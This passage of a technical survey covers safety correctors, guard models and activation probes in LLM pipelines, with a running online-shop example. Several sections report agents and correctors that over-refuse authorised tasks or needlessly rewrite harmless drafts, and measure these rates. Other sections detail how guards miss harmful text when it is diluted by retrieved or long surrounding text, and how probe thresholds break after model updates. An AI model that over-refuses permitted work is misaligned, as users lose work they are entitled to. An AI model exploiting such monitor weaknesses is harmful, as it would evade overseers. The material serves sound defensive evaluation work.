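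Correctors that rewrite an agent's reasoning provide evidence on current models. Yang and colleagues trained one with essentially the same loss as Aligner, using three kinds of example. The target output copies reasoning that is safe and useful, redirects reasoning that leads to harm, and returns the agent to work if it is refusing a task it is allowed to do. *MirrorGuard* (2026), a corrector for agents that operate computers, also has an explicit instruction to output safe reasoning word for word.

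Yang and colleagues compared their corrector with an untrained one and with Thought-Aligner, an earlier 7-billion-parameter corrector used as released. Each cell gives the share of risky-looking authorised tasks the agent completed, then the share of covert harmful tasks it handled safely.

| Upstream model | No corrector | Untrained corrector | Thought-Aligner | Yang and colleagues' corrector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
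| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% / 99.5% | 46.7% / 87.6% | 32.6% / 99.7% | 57.8% / 99.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.6% / 91.2% | 56.4% / 89.7% | 51.6% / 95.2% | 58.9% / 95.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 23.7% / 87.2% | 38.9% / 88.6% | 45.3% / 90.7% | 55.6% / 97.0% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 38.5% / 83.5% | 41.9% / 83.9% | 37.3% / 88.7% | 50.8% / 94.1% |

Much of the gain in completed tasks came simply from having another model rewrite the reasoning. For GPT-5.5, the untrained corrector accounts for 18 of the 29 points gained in task completion, but it also lowered the agent's safety by nearly 12 points, which the trained corrector did not. Thought-Aligner made all four agents safer and three of them more useful, so a small corrector can help a much stronger model on tasks from another team's benchmark.

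Yang and colleagues tested their own corrector on ten systems. Completion rose in all ten, by between 6.0 and 31.9 points, and safety on covert harmful tasks held steady or improved in eight. This is wider coverage than Aligner's three new models, but Yang and colleagues do not name the models whose reasoning they used for training, so it is unclear how many of the ten were new to the corrector.

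### Changing answers that were fine

A corrector over-corrects when it changes a draft that needed no change. Ji and colleagues' published examples include some likely cases. When a user was proud of having built a shelf from odd parts, Llama2-70B-Chat congratulated them and offered help with its stability. The 13-billion-parameter Aligner kept most of this but added a promise that the shelf would be sturdy and a long, tangled sentence about the value of encouragement. In another example, Alpaca-7B suggested that a parent who had caught a daughter watching forbidden videos take away her tablet. Aligner recommended an honest conversation instead, which is kinder, but both are ordinary parenting choices.

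Azmat and colleagues' results allow an estimate of how often this happens. Aligner does not label answers as harmful, so they counted a draft as judged harmful if its similarity to the corrector's output fell below 0.5. The share of harmless drafts that each corrector substantially rewrote can be calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy. The ranges cover three measures of similarity.

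| Harmless answers rewritten | BeaverTails | SafeRLHF | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligner | 23–31% | 48–59% | 16–22% |
| Granite corrector | 8% | 24% | 2% |
| Ethical corrector, used alone | over 99% | 97–98% | 97–99% |

The Granite corrector is Azmat and colleagues' own 2-billion-parameter model, which first labels an answer as harmful or harmless and rewrites it only if it labels it harmful. Its figures are the shares of harmless answers that it labelled harmful. The ethical corrector is one of Ngweta and colleagues' specialised correctors. A classifier normally decides when to use it, and the last row shows what happens without that classifier.

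The Granite corrector's restraint also meant that it missed 22% to 33% of the harmful answers, while Aligner left 10% to 21% of them largely unchanged. A similarity score does not measure whether a rewrite improved or damaged an answer, and some of Aligner's rewrites may have been improvements, since it was trained to make answers more helpful as well as safer.

Over-correction also varied with the data. Aligner rewrote about a fifth of the harmless answers in XSTest but about half of those in SafeRLHF, which is closely related to its training data. Developers therefore need to measure the rate on the drafts the corrector will receive. When almost all drafts are harmless, even a moderate rate can mean that most rewrites are unnecessary. For example, if 99,000 of 100,000 drafts are harmless, a corrector that substantially rewrites 20% of harmless drafts and 88% of harmful ones will make 20,680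 substantial rewrites. Of these, 19,800 (96%) will be rewrites of harmless drafts.

The amount of correction may be adjustable. Ji and colleagues found a direction in Aligner's activations that distinguishes correcting from copying. As they added more or less of it, the average amount of editing changed almost linearly, from plain copying to heavy rewriting. An operator could perhaps use this to reduce unnecessary corrections, but the experiment did not measure how many necessary corrections would also be lost.

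### A squad of specialists

Ngweta and colleagues used separate correctors for ethics, factual accuracy and helpfulness. Each has an inspector, a small classifier that scores how well an answer meets that corrector's aim. They created the training data with Falcon-40B, an open model, by giving it a few principles and five worked examples for each aim. This produced over 100,000 triples per aim without human labelling.

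The inspectors first score each draft on all three aims. The system starts with the corrector for the aim with the lowest average score over a batch of drafts, and applies it to each draft that scores below 0.5 on that aim. The inspectors then score the results again, and the next corrector runs only on drafts that still score below 0.5 on its aim. A draft can therefore pass through zero to three correctors.

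The squad's answers beat the upstream models' uncorrected answers on both test sets, but whether they beat Aligner's depended on the data. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the answer from the squad, which was built on Phi-2, to Aligner's.

| Upstream model | Squad's own synthetic test set | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B | 60% | 39% |
| Llama 2 13B | 64% | 35% |
| Llama 2 70B | 65% | 39% |

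Each system won on the data that more closely resembled its own training data. Falcon-40B generated both the squad's training questions and the synthetic test questions, while Aligner's training queries share sources with BeaverTails. Gaps in the squad's topic coverage cannot explain the difference, because this BeaverTails comparison used only four categories that Ngweta and colleagues considered relevant to their correctors. Aligner, the generalist, was also larger and learned partly from human corrections, so specialisation was not the only difference between the systems.

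Ngweta and colleagues acknowledge that the squad works on the categories its correctors cover. They tested it on drafts from Llama 2 13B across all 14 BeaverTails categories, and it improved on the base model in every one. It also beat the chat version of Llama 2 13B on the four covered categories, but it was less effective on the other ten. They propose training more correctors to fill the gaps, which requires someone to know which harms are missing.

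Specialised correctors can also undo one another's changes. Ngweta and colleagues simulated two correctors with artificial data. When the two aims were independent, the system met both after two corrections, and when one aim helped the other, one correction was enough. When the aims conflicted, the system failed to meet both within five steps. Their real correctors seemed to reinforce one another, since most of the improvement in all three inspectors' scores came from the first correction. This may be partly because all three inspectors were trained to distinguish Falcon-40B's poor answers from its corrected ones, so any text that resembles a Falcon-40B correction might score well with all of them.

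### One general corrector or several specialists

A general corrector is practical because nobody has to decide in advance which kind of harm a draft contains. It can repair an answer that is both insulting and dangerous in one pass, and it may help with harms that no specialist was assigned to handle. An operator can also steer it to some extent. Ji and colleagues found that instructing Aligner to favour empathy improved its corrections of GPT-4's answers by 17.7% over the version without the instruction. Instructing it to favour helpfulness improved them by 21.7%, and instructing it to favour harmlessness by only 0.2%.

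Specialist correctors are easier to change than general ones. If a shop adopts a rule against promising delivery dates, it can train one small corrector for that rule and leave the others alone, whereas it would have to retrain a general corrector and recheck everything it does. But a specialist's results depend on its inspector. If the inspector catches 80% of violations and the corrector repairs 80% of those, the pair fixes 64% of all violations. False alarms also add up. Three inspectors that each wrongly flag 5% of good drafts, independently of one another, would together send about 14% of good drafts for rewriting.

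Current evidence favours the general corrector as a starting point. Aligner beat the squad on BeaverTails even within the squad's own categories, and the ethical corrector rewrote nearly everything when it ran without an inspector. A specialist makes most sense for a narrow rule that a general corrector could not have learned. None of these studies tested that case, in which the specialist would need to beat a current chat model with the rule in its prompt.

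## Fitting a correction module into a pipeline

Most tests of correctors end with a judge reading one reply. In a working system, other software may use the reply before anyone reads it. The online shop's assistant drafts a message to the customer and a call to the refund tool, and the website, the refund tool and the assistant's memory each use part of that output. A developer who adds a corrector therefore has to decide what it receives, what it may change, and what happens to the uncorrected version.

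### Conditions on the interface

Let *x* be the query, *c* the context (retrieved pages, tool results and memory), *y* the draft, and *C*(*x*, *c*, *y*) the corrector's output. A developer can test three conditions directly:

- *F*(*C*(*x*, *c*, *y*)) = *F*(*y*), where *F* picks out the parts that must not change, such as amounts and order numbers
- *C*(*x*, *c*, *y*) = *y* whenever *y* is safe
- *C*(*x*, *c*, *C*(*x*, *c*, *y*)) = *C*(*x*, *c*, *y*), so a second pass changes nothing more

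The remaining conditions concern the system around the corrector: what *c* contains, what happens when the corrector abstains or fails, and whether later steps receive the draft or the corrected text.

Suppose the assistant writes to the customer with the faulty kettle, "I've refunded your £40, and you can keep using the kettle in the meantime." A corrector that reads only the query and the draft, as Aligner does, could probably remove the dangerous advice. But if the refund tool returned an error, the claim about the refund is false, and the corrector can detect this only if *c* includes the tool's result.

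*Bridging the Safety Gap* (Han, Avestimehr and He, 2025) describes a system in which a detector compares the answer with the retrieved text. If the detector finds a hallucination, meaning a false or unsupported statement, it writes an explanation. A 1.6-billion-parameter repair model then receives the question, the retrieved text, the answer and the explanation. The repair model fixed 80.7% of the hallucinations in a test on 100 records from the same collection as its training data. All its training examples contained a faulty answer, so it never learned to leave a good one unchanged. It relies on the detector to identify which answers need repair, and the detector was right only 78% of the time.

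### Output that other programs can read

The refund call is in JSON, a structured format in which one misplaced comma can stop the receiving program. A corrector that rewrites freely easily breaks such formats. Even with plain messages, Campbell and colleagues found that their corrector sometimes added an explanation, and the layout varied too much for a program to separate the explanation from the message, so they had the corrector put the message between fixed markers.

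Before anything else uses the corrected version, a program can confirm that the JSON is valid and that the citations, amounts and order numbers match the draft. *Rewrite, Then Veto* (2026) describes a finer check for a different task, correcting errors in scanned historical texts. The check aligns the rewritten text with the original character by character and vetoes individual edits. It worked with new rewriters without retraining, although it did not help all of them. In the shop, a similar check could accept the removal of the dangerous advice and veto a change to "£40". If the amount itself is wrong, the corrector should reject the draft, because the right number has to come from the shop's records.

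### Needless edits over many steps

If a corrector needlessly edits a share *p* of safe outputs, and the *n* steps of a run are independent, then

probability of at least one needless edit = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 2% and *n* = 10, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Some of these edits only change the wording, but others could remove an order number that the next step needs.

The steps are unlikely to be fully independent. Every step in the kettle case may mention an electric shock, and a corrector that needlessly edits one such step will probably do the same to the next. Fewer than 18% of runs would then contain a needless edit, but the affected runs would tend to contain several, so the average would stay at 0.2 needless edits per run.

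A rate of 2% is also low for a corrector that rewrites freely. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) tested two methods of correcting Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to factual and reasoning questions. The first spoiled 7.5% of the answers that were already right and fixed 40.8% of the wrong ones. The second spoiled 4.5% and fixed 47.1%. At these rates, ten independent steps would produce at least one spoiled answer in 54% of runs with the first method and 37% with the second. The first method would lower accuracy if more than about 84% of the answers were right to begin with, and the second if more than about 91% were.

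### Running the corrector twice

A corrector often runs on the same text more than once, because a program may retry after a timeout or the shop may check each step and then the finished message. If the corrector softens the wording a little each time, a clear warning about the kettle could become a vague suggestion.

The condition still allows gradual improvement. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes an earlier corrector, by Welleck and colleagues, that can run repeatedly to improve an answer step by step. Such a corrector should eventually reach a text that it leaves unchanged. Extra passes do not always help, though. In *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025), three GPT models tried to tidy up sentences whose grammar another model had deliberately overcorrected, and overall performance fell. A developer can easily test for the problem by running the corrector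 on its own outputs and counting the changes.

### Failures, later steps and memory

A corrector may time out, return broken JSON or return nothing. Campbell and colleagues instruct the corrector to return an empty string if the draft is harmless. A crash can also produce an empty string, so a program that treats every empty string as approval would then send an unchecked draft. A separate status field, with values such as "unchanged", "corrected" and "failed", prevents this. When the status is "failed", the shop could still send a reply about delivery times but hold a refund call for a member of staff.

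The corrected reply also has to match what the system does. Suppose the corrector changes "I've refunded your £40" to "A colleague will look into your refund", but the refund tool still runs the call from the original draft. The customer gets the money and a message telling her to wait. When a correction affects an action, the assistant should regenerate the tool call from the corrected text, and no tool call should run until the check is complete.

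The system's memory should likewise store the corrected text instead of the draft. Otherwise, the advice to keep using the kettle may return in the customer's next conversation, and the corrector will have to catch it again. Staff still need the draft to investigate errors, so it can go into a log that the models do not read.

### How activated LoRA reuses the conversation

The router and six correctors in Campbell and colleagues' system are activated LoRA adapters. The correctors cover general harm, profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behaviour and violence.

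Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small addition to some of them. If *W* is a weight matrix with *d* rows and *k* columns, the adapted matrix is

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and *r* is small. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 with *r* = 32, *W* contains 16.8 million numbers and the adapter about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. Many adapters can therefore share one copy of the base model in memory.

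Ordinary LoRA has a drawback when a system switches adapters in the middle of a conversation. At each attention layer, the model computes a key and a value for every token:

*K*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ *W*ᴷ and *V*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ *W*ⱽ

Here *x*ᵢ is the model's internal representation of token *i* at that layer. To write the next token, the model uses the keys to compute a weight for each earlier token, then combines the tokens' values using those weights. Later tokens cannot affect earlier ones, so the keys and values of the existing text never change. The server stores them in a key-value cache and computes new ones only for the newest token.

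A LoRA adapter changes *W*ᴷ and *W*ⱽ, so the stored keys and values no longer fit. Before it can write a word, the adapted model has to process the whole conversation again, through every layer. Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, avoid this by switching the adapter on only at token *t*, where a short trigger phrase begins:

*K*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ *W*ᴷ for *i* < *t*, and *K*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ (*W*ᴷ + Δᴷ) for *i* ≥ *t*

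Δᴷ is the adapter's addition to the key weights, and the values follow the same rule. The keys and values before the trigger are identical to the base model's, so the adapter can start from the stored cache. If the shop's retrieved pages, memory and messages total 5,000 tokens and the trigger is 20 tokens, an ordinary adapter has to process 5,020 tokens before it can answer, while an activated one has to process only 20.

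The saving has a small drawback. An activated adapter cannot reprocess the earlier text to suit its own task, and Greenewald and colleagues found that it sometimes needs a larger *r* than ordinary LoRA to do equally well. Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*, mention a slight loss of quality on more complex tasks, such as those with longer outputs, and correction is such a task.

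In Campbell and colleagues' system, each adapter has its own trigger. The router's trigger comes right after the draft. If the router detects harm, the program replaces that trigger with the one for the matching corrector. The corrected reply then replaces the draft in the conversation, so later turns build on the safer text.

A module that corrects only one harm per reply can break the condition that a second pass leaves the text unchanged. If a draft is both profane and violent, the first pass might correct only the profanity, and a second pass could then detect the violence and change the text again.

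### How well the router and correctors worked

Campbell and colleagues trained and tested their system on BeaverTails, SafeRLHF and HarmfulQA, using Granite models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. The router's F1 was above 80% on all three datasets. It beat other models guided only by a prompt, except that the 12-billion-parameter Gemma did about as well on SafeRLHF and HarmfulQA.

Granite Guardian supplied the category labels, so the F1 measures agreement with that guard. The router learned from thousands of these labelled examples, while the prompted models had none. Part of the router's lead may therefore come from matching Granite Guardian's labelling patterns rather than from classifying harm more accurately.

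Two judge models compared each corrected reply with the original. The table shows how often the Llama 70B judge preferred the corrections written by the 2-billion-parameter Granite model. The figures are averages over the six categories, calculated from the published results.

| Corrector | BeaverTails | SafeRLHF | HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Granite with a prompt | 95.3% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
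| Trained correctors without the router | 96.3% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Trained correctors, then a router trained on top | 85.2% | 91.3% | 96.7% |
| Trained correctors, then joint training with the router | 75.2% | 78.0% | 94.8% |
| Router and correctors trained together from the start | 84.0% | 84.8% | 98.5% |

Training the correctors made almost no difference, since untuned Granite already won nearly every comparison. The complete system did worse than untuned Granite on every dataset. On BeaverTails, its best version scored about 10 points lower. The router may have sent some drafts to the wrong corrector or passed them as harmless.

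The test was also easy because the datasets' labels already marked the originals as unsafe. Campbell and colleagues built each training example from an unsafe response and a safe one, so the correctors were not trained to copy a safe draft. The router has to leave safe drafts alone, and the paper gives no separate figure for how often it does, so the shop could not put a value of *p* into the ten-step calculation.

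Campbell and colleagues suggest that joint training could help an operator adapt existing correctors to new data, but none of their tests crossed datasets. Their results come from test portions of the same three datasets that supplied the training data, so the F1 above 80% on those datasets doesn't show how the router would handle a fourth.

### How much time the shared cache saves

The speed tests compared activated LoRA with ordinary LoRA on the 2-billion-parameter Granite, using a consumer graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. The system called the router and a corrector at each of five turns, in conversations of up to 5,000 tokens. As the conversation grew, the delay before the first word stayed constant with activated LoRA but rose with ordinary LoRA, because ordinary LoRA required the server to process the text twice per turn, once for the router and once for the corrector.

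Li and colleagues compared activated adapters with ordinary LoRA on models of up to 123 billion parameters. With prompts of about 65,000 tokens, the step using the activated adapter ran up to 58 times faster. With a 1,024-token prompt, the activated adapter took 84% of its input from the cache, while the ordinary one took none.

These adapters wrote only 16 tokens each, which suits a router better than a corrector. With a shared cache, a corrector doesn't have to process the conversation again, but it still has to write a full reply, which the base model must then process before the next turn. Greenewald and colleagues consider this extra processing minor because adapters' outputs are often short and processing existing text is much faster than writing new text. The cache also saves less work on a busy server. In Li and colleagues' tests, heavy traffic with long prompts filled the memory,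 and the server overwrote stored conversations before the adapters could use them.

### Detection, grounding and repair in TorchOpera

*TorchOpera* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2024) places correction in a larger pipeline with three kinds of component. A detection node rejects unsafe queries and later checks the answer for hallucinations. A grounding node adds retrieved knowledge to the query. A repair node then fixes the answer with small models or "wrappers", short programs that follow fixed rules. The design assumes that established language models rarely write toxic answers, so its output check would not replace a corrector for harmful text.

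One wrapper finds the web links in an answer, looks them up in a database of dangerous sites and adds a warning at the top if necessary. In the similar 2025 system, this took about 1 second per answer and found every link, but judged only 83% of them correctly. Mistral 7B took 11 seconds and judged 46% correctly. A rule-based wrapper like this suits the shop because it only adds a warning, leaving amounts and order numbers unchanged. It can still fail the second-pass condition, because a second run will add another warning unless the wrapper checks for an existing one.

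If a repair fails, TorchOpera sends the faulty answer back to the grounding node, which builds a new prompt, and the main model tries again. This is more useful than returning nothing, but the shop would need to limit the number of attempts and keep the refund tool from acting on rejected drafts.

### Safety adapters that leave no draft to correct

Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, change the model's choice of words as it writes. A small network runs beside the base model, reads its internal activations and produces its own scores for the next token. The system combines the two sets of scores:

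next-token probabilities = softmax(λ *z*_base + (1 − λ) *z*_adapter)

When λ is 1, the output is exactly what the base model would generate alone. In the "targeted" version, a second adapter classifies the prompt, and λ stays at 1 unless that adapter labels the prompt unsafe. The system also generates only one text, so there is no need to choose whether to store a draft or a correction in memory.

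Krishna and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B, a model without explicit safety training. The targeted version and ordinary safety training with LoRA both cut the score for harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 0.58 to 0.04. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell from 51.2% to 48.7% with the targeted version and to 46.0% with the ordinary training.

The adapter can change an answer only if the classifier labels the question unsafe, so the 2.5-point loss means that the classifier needlessly triggered the adapter on at least 2.5% of the exam questions. The true share may be higher, since some answers may have stayed correct despite the adapter.

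The classifier checks only the prompt. A customer's polite question about a kettle would pass, so the adapter would not correct dangerous advice in the reply. The method also does not guarantee valid JSON when the adapter is active.

### Selective correction in RISA

Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RISA*, let the model answer first and then ask whether it was right to answer or refuse. Fixed rules score prompts that match clear patterns, and a probe scores the rest from the model's activations. The system compares this score with what the model did:

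- If the prompt looks harmful and the model answered, a fixed refusal replaces the answer.
- If the prompt looks harmless and the model refused, the model tries again with added guidance.
- In all other cases, including prompts too unlike the probe's training data, the first response stands.

For three small models, the refusal rate on harmful requests from HarmBench rose from 68% to 90%, from 67% to 98% and from 77% to 95%. Overturning mistaken refusals was harder. Qwen3-4B refused 107 of 200 harmless prompts that sounded sensitive, and the system triggered a new attempt for 84 of them. New attempts alone lowered the refusal rate by only 10 percentage points, or about 20 prompts, so most apparently ended in another refusal.

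Chang and colleagues also counted needless edits. On 3,153 science and mathematics exam questions, the system replaced 1.49%, 0.16% and 0.06% of the three models' answers with refusals. It changed none of their answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems. On harmless prompts that sounded sensitive, it replaced between 1% and 12% of the answers the models had given. In a pipeline with ten independent steps, a rate of 0.06% per step would cause at least one needless edit in 0.6% of runs, and a rate of 12% would do so in over 70% of runs. A shop whose customers write about electric shocks may be closer to the 12% rate.

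Running the correction module a second time should change nothing, provided the model always gives the same output for the same input. The score depends only on the prompt, so it does not change. A fixed refusal already matches a high score, so it stays. A successful new attempt likewise matches a low score, and repeating an unsuccessful one would produce the same text.

The system handles failures less consistently. If a new attempt comes back empty, the user receives the original refusal, which is safe. But if the model has already answered a prompt that is unlike the training data, and no rule matches, the answer goes through unchecked. The system also never checks an answer's content beyond whether it is a refusal. If a fixed refusal replaced a refund call, the output would not be valid JSON.

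| System | Decides from | Changes | If it abstains or a fix fails | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues' router and correctors | Conversation and draft | The draft | Draft stands if the router finds no harm | Model weights |
| Han and colleagues' TorchOpera | Query, retrieved text and answer | The answer, or a warning above it | Main model tries again | Text only |
| Krishna and colleagues' targeted adapters | Activations on the prompt | Choice of words | Base model writes alone if the prompt seems safe | Activations and token scores |
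| Chang and colleagues' RISA | Prompt, and whether the model refused | The whole reply | First response stands | Activations |

### Speed or portability

Designs that reuse the main model's computation are fast because they are tied to that model. Krishna and colleagues' safety classifiers add less than 1% to the computation, while a separate guard as large as the main model doubles it. Campbell and colleagues' adapters would lose the benefit of the shared cache if they checked another model's text. If the shop changes its language model, it has to train a new router and six new correctors.

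An external corrector avoids this. Welleck and colleagues found that a corrector trained with one model worked about as well with a larger model as a corrector trained specifically for the larger one. The shop could therefore change its language model and keep its corrector, but would still have to test the new pair. It would also have to run a second model that reads the conversation separately. That model can keep its own cache between turns, but the cache takes up more memory.

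The shop would gain more from a shared cache in longer conversations. The cache would save little on a single question with a short product page, but it could save a great deal when an agent rereads tens of thousands of tokens of records at every step, particularly on the router, which has to run even when nothing needs correcting.

Campbell and colleagues' results also suggest a simpler setup. If an untuned model corrects drafts as well as trained correctors do, developers can simply end the conversation with an instruction to correct the draft. The model then reuses its own cache without an adapter, and developers can keep the instruction when they switch to the next model.

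Detection seems to need training more than rewriting does. Krishna and colleagues tried a similar added instruction for judging responses from BeaverTails. Qwen2.5 7B reached an AUROC of only 0.57 with the instruction, compared with 0.93 with a trained adapter. The gap was smaller for Gemma 2 9B, which scored 0.86 and 0.93. For a team that runs its own model, a trained detector with a prompted corrector would therefore be a sensible first design to test. If the team uses a model through an API, the detector would have to be external.

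## How other components change a module's judgments

A team with a good detector and corrector will want to test them once and keep them while it replaces other parts of the system. Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026) make the case for this in *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems*. One of their eight design patterns is the guardrail, which uses one filter before the model and one after it to enforce safety rules independently of the model. They write that this lets safety guarantees hold across different model configurations, and that developers can audit and update the filters without modifying the model.

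The reasoning for separate filters is sensible. Without filters, a system's safety depends entirely on its model's behaviour, so it is in doubt whenever the model changes. A separate filter keeps the same code and weights when the model is replaced. Some filters are guaranteed to work the same way with any model. For example, a program that blocks every refund above £100 will do so whichever model requests the refund.

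A guard model catches only a share of harmful texts, such as 90%, and that share depends on which texts the system sends it. Gravara and colleagues did not test whether the share stays the same when other components change, because none of their three case studies includes a guardrail. Their question-answering study gives some reason to doubt that it would. The best number of retrieved passages was 5 when a router sent most questions to a large commercial model, and 15 when it sent most of them to a small local one. Gravara and colleagues conclude that developers cannot tune such choices in isolation.

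### Adding a retriever

She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, tested whether guards change their verdicts when harmless documents surround the text they check. They measured this with the flip rate:

flip rate = cases where the verdict changes / all cases

The flip rate needs no labels because it compares a guard with itself. But a changed verdict may be an improvement, so She and colleagues also separated negative flips, from right to wrong, from positive flips, from wrong to right. The two together determine the effect on errors:

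change in error rate = flip rate × (negative share of flips − positive share of flips)

The researchers took 6,795 harmful queries from seven benchmarks and used BM25, a retriever that matches keywords, to find five English Wikipedia passages for each. They tested Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, along with OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models, which they prompted to act as guards. Each guard judged every query as an input, first alone and then with its passages.

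For the output check, eight language models answered the queries using the passages, producing 54,179 answers. Each guard judged every answer twice, once with the query alone and once with the query and passages. Because the answer was identical both times, the verdict should have stayed the same.

| | Input checks | Output checks |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five guards | 3–24% | 5–15% |
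| Negative share of flips | 72% | 64% |

Llama Guard 4 was the least stable input guard, changing 24% of its verdicts. Of those changes, 90% were from harmful to safe. Since every query was harmful, its recall must have fallen by about 19 percentage points (24 × (0.9 − 0.1)). Across the five guards, the share of harmful queries missed rose by an average of 7.3 points.

The 64% for output checks is less certain. The answers had no labels, so the team labelled 150 flips by hand, 30 for each guard. Llama Guard 4 had 24 negative flips out of 30, meaning a correct judgment became wrong, while Llama Guard 3 had only 10 because most of its flips were corrections.

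One passage changed nearly as many verdicts as several did. As an output guard, gpt-oss-20B changed 12.4% of its verdicts with one passage and 15.5% with eight, and the other guards' rates rose by at most 1.5 points. But when Llama Guard 4 checked inputs, the share of its changed verdicts that were new misses rather than corrections rose from 55% with one passage to 95% with ten.

Irrelevant passages also changed the guards' judgments. Using random Wikipedia passages instead of relevant ones lowered the flip rate of four of the five output guards by only 1.4 to 2.6 points, and made Llama Guard 4 less stable as an input guard. A second retriever, which matches meaning instead of keywords, lowered most flip rates but didn't change the overall pattern.

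A guard's stability on inputs poorly predicted its stability on outputs. gpt-oss-20B was the second most stable input guard but the least stable output guard. Among the Llama Guards, version 3 was the most stable on inputs and the least stable on outputs. A shop that tested a guard on customers' messages would need to test it again before using it on the assistant's replies.

### Why harmless text favours the verdict "safe"

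She and colleagues repeated the input test with 1,569 safe queries, chosen because they sound harmful. The guards changed about 14% of their verdicts. A third of these changes introduced a false alarm, and the rest removed one. Adding passages thus caused more misses on harmful queries and fewer false alarms on safe ones, which is consistent with harmless text moving verdicts towards "safe". The output checks show less of this bias. Of the 200 output flips that the team labelled, including 50 on safe queries, 46.5% went from "safe" to "unsafe".

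She and her colleagues suggest two explanations. Guards may associate encyclopaedic text with safe content, or they may default to "safe" when a longer input makes them less certain. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) provide evidence in *LongGuard* for a third, that the harmful part becomes too small a share of the input. They placed short labelled texts inside Wikipedia articles and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. Across 13 guards, average recall fell from 76% to 25%, while the share of safe items the guards passed fell by only about 1 percentage point on average.

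In this test the input grew longer as the harmful share shrank, so the team isolated the effect of length by filling the whole input with copies of the harmful text. Recall then fell from 85% to 68%, about a third of the original drop, so most of the loss came from dilution rather than length. In six guards that the team examined more closely, the share of attention on the harmful text fell three- to fivefold as the surrounding text grew. Cutting the input down to the harmful text raised average recall from 47.8% to 70.2%, while keeping the same amount of random filler instead lowered it to 24.0%.

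Dilution would also explain why adding one retrieved passage causes most of the change in a module's judgments. A passage in She and colleagues' test has at least 1,000 characters, or roughly 170 words. With no passages, a 15-word query is the whole input. It makes up about 8% of the input with one passage and about 2% with five.

### Remedies for a diluted input

The two remedies that She and colleagues tried helped little. Telling gpt-oss-120B to reason at length lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 points on inputs and 1.5 on outputs. The smaller gpt-oss model ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about a fifth of cases. Telling the guards to ignore retrieved documents reduced flips for all five output guards and three of the five input guards, but it raised the negative share for four of the input guards.

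Chen and colleagues split long inputs into pieces and flagged the whole input if the guard flagged any piece. When they chose the piece size separately for each guard and input length, the six guards' average F1 on the test set rose from 65 to 82. Splitting takes more computation, and each piece is another chance for a false alarm. An input of 32,768 words makes 64 pieces of 512 words, so a guard with an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each piece would flag 47% of harmless inputs of that length. The higher F1 shows that the benefit outweighed the false alarms on the test set, but almost all of the shop's messages are harmless, so false alarms would matter more there.

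A developer can also train the guard on long inputs. *AprielGuard* (2025), from the software company ServiceNow, describes an 8-billion-parameter guard whose training data include sequences of up to 32,000 tokens.

For retrieval, a simpler option is to keep the retrieved passages away from the guard. An input guard can check the customer's message before the retriever adds anything, and an output guard can receive the original message and the reply. She et al. used this arrangement as their baseline. However, the guard would miss anything harmful in the retrieved pages, and some replies make no sense without them. For example, whether "Yes, follow the second method on that page" is good advice depends on the page.

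### Updating the model under a frozen probe

A probe depends on the main model more directly, because it takes the model's activations as input. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, froze the probes, and scored the same prompts again after 12 kinds of update to the models. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases, compared with 43% to 54% after fine-tuning. Probes for personal data were the most fragile, with drops of this size in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that separate unsafe prompts from similar safe ones.

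A probe's ranking of prompts often stays about the same after larger changes to a model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that distillation (training on another model's outputs) rotated the direction separating safe from harmful prompts by 30 to 35 degrees in four models, but the transferred probes' scores changed by about 0.01 in either direction.

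But the operator's threshold also has to keep working when the model is updated. Shire and Kim tested this in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then updated the model without changing the probe or threshold. They counted a threshold as failing if the false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. The 18 main comparisons cover 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters.

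The threshold failed in 8 of 9 comparisons in the first phase and 3 of 9 in the second. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any of the 18, and none of the probes would have counted as out of date under Duan's criteria, which use AUROC. The table shows six of the comparisons.

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Recall before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat version | 17.4 | 40%, 79% | 0.917, 0.911 |
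| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat version | 6.8 | 41%, 68% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat version | 1.6 | 37%, 43% | 0.909, 0.913 |
| Llama 3 8B chat to Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2.3 | 77%, 84% | 0.981, 0.981 |
| Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini | 1.2 | 73%, 74% | 0.978, 0.977 |
| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74%, 37% | 0.978, 0.973 |

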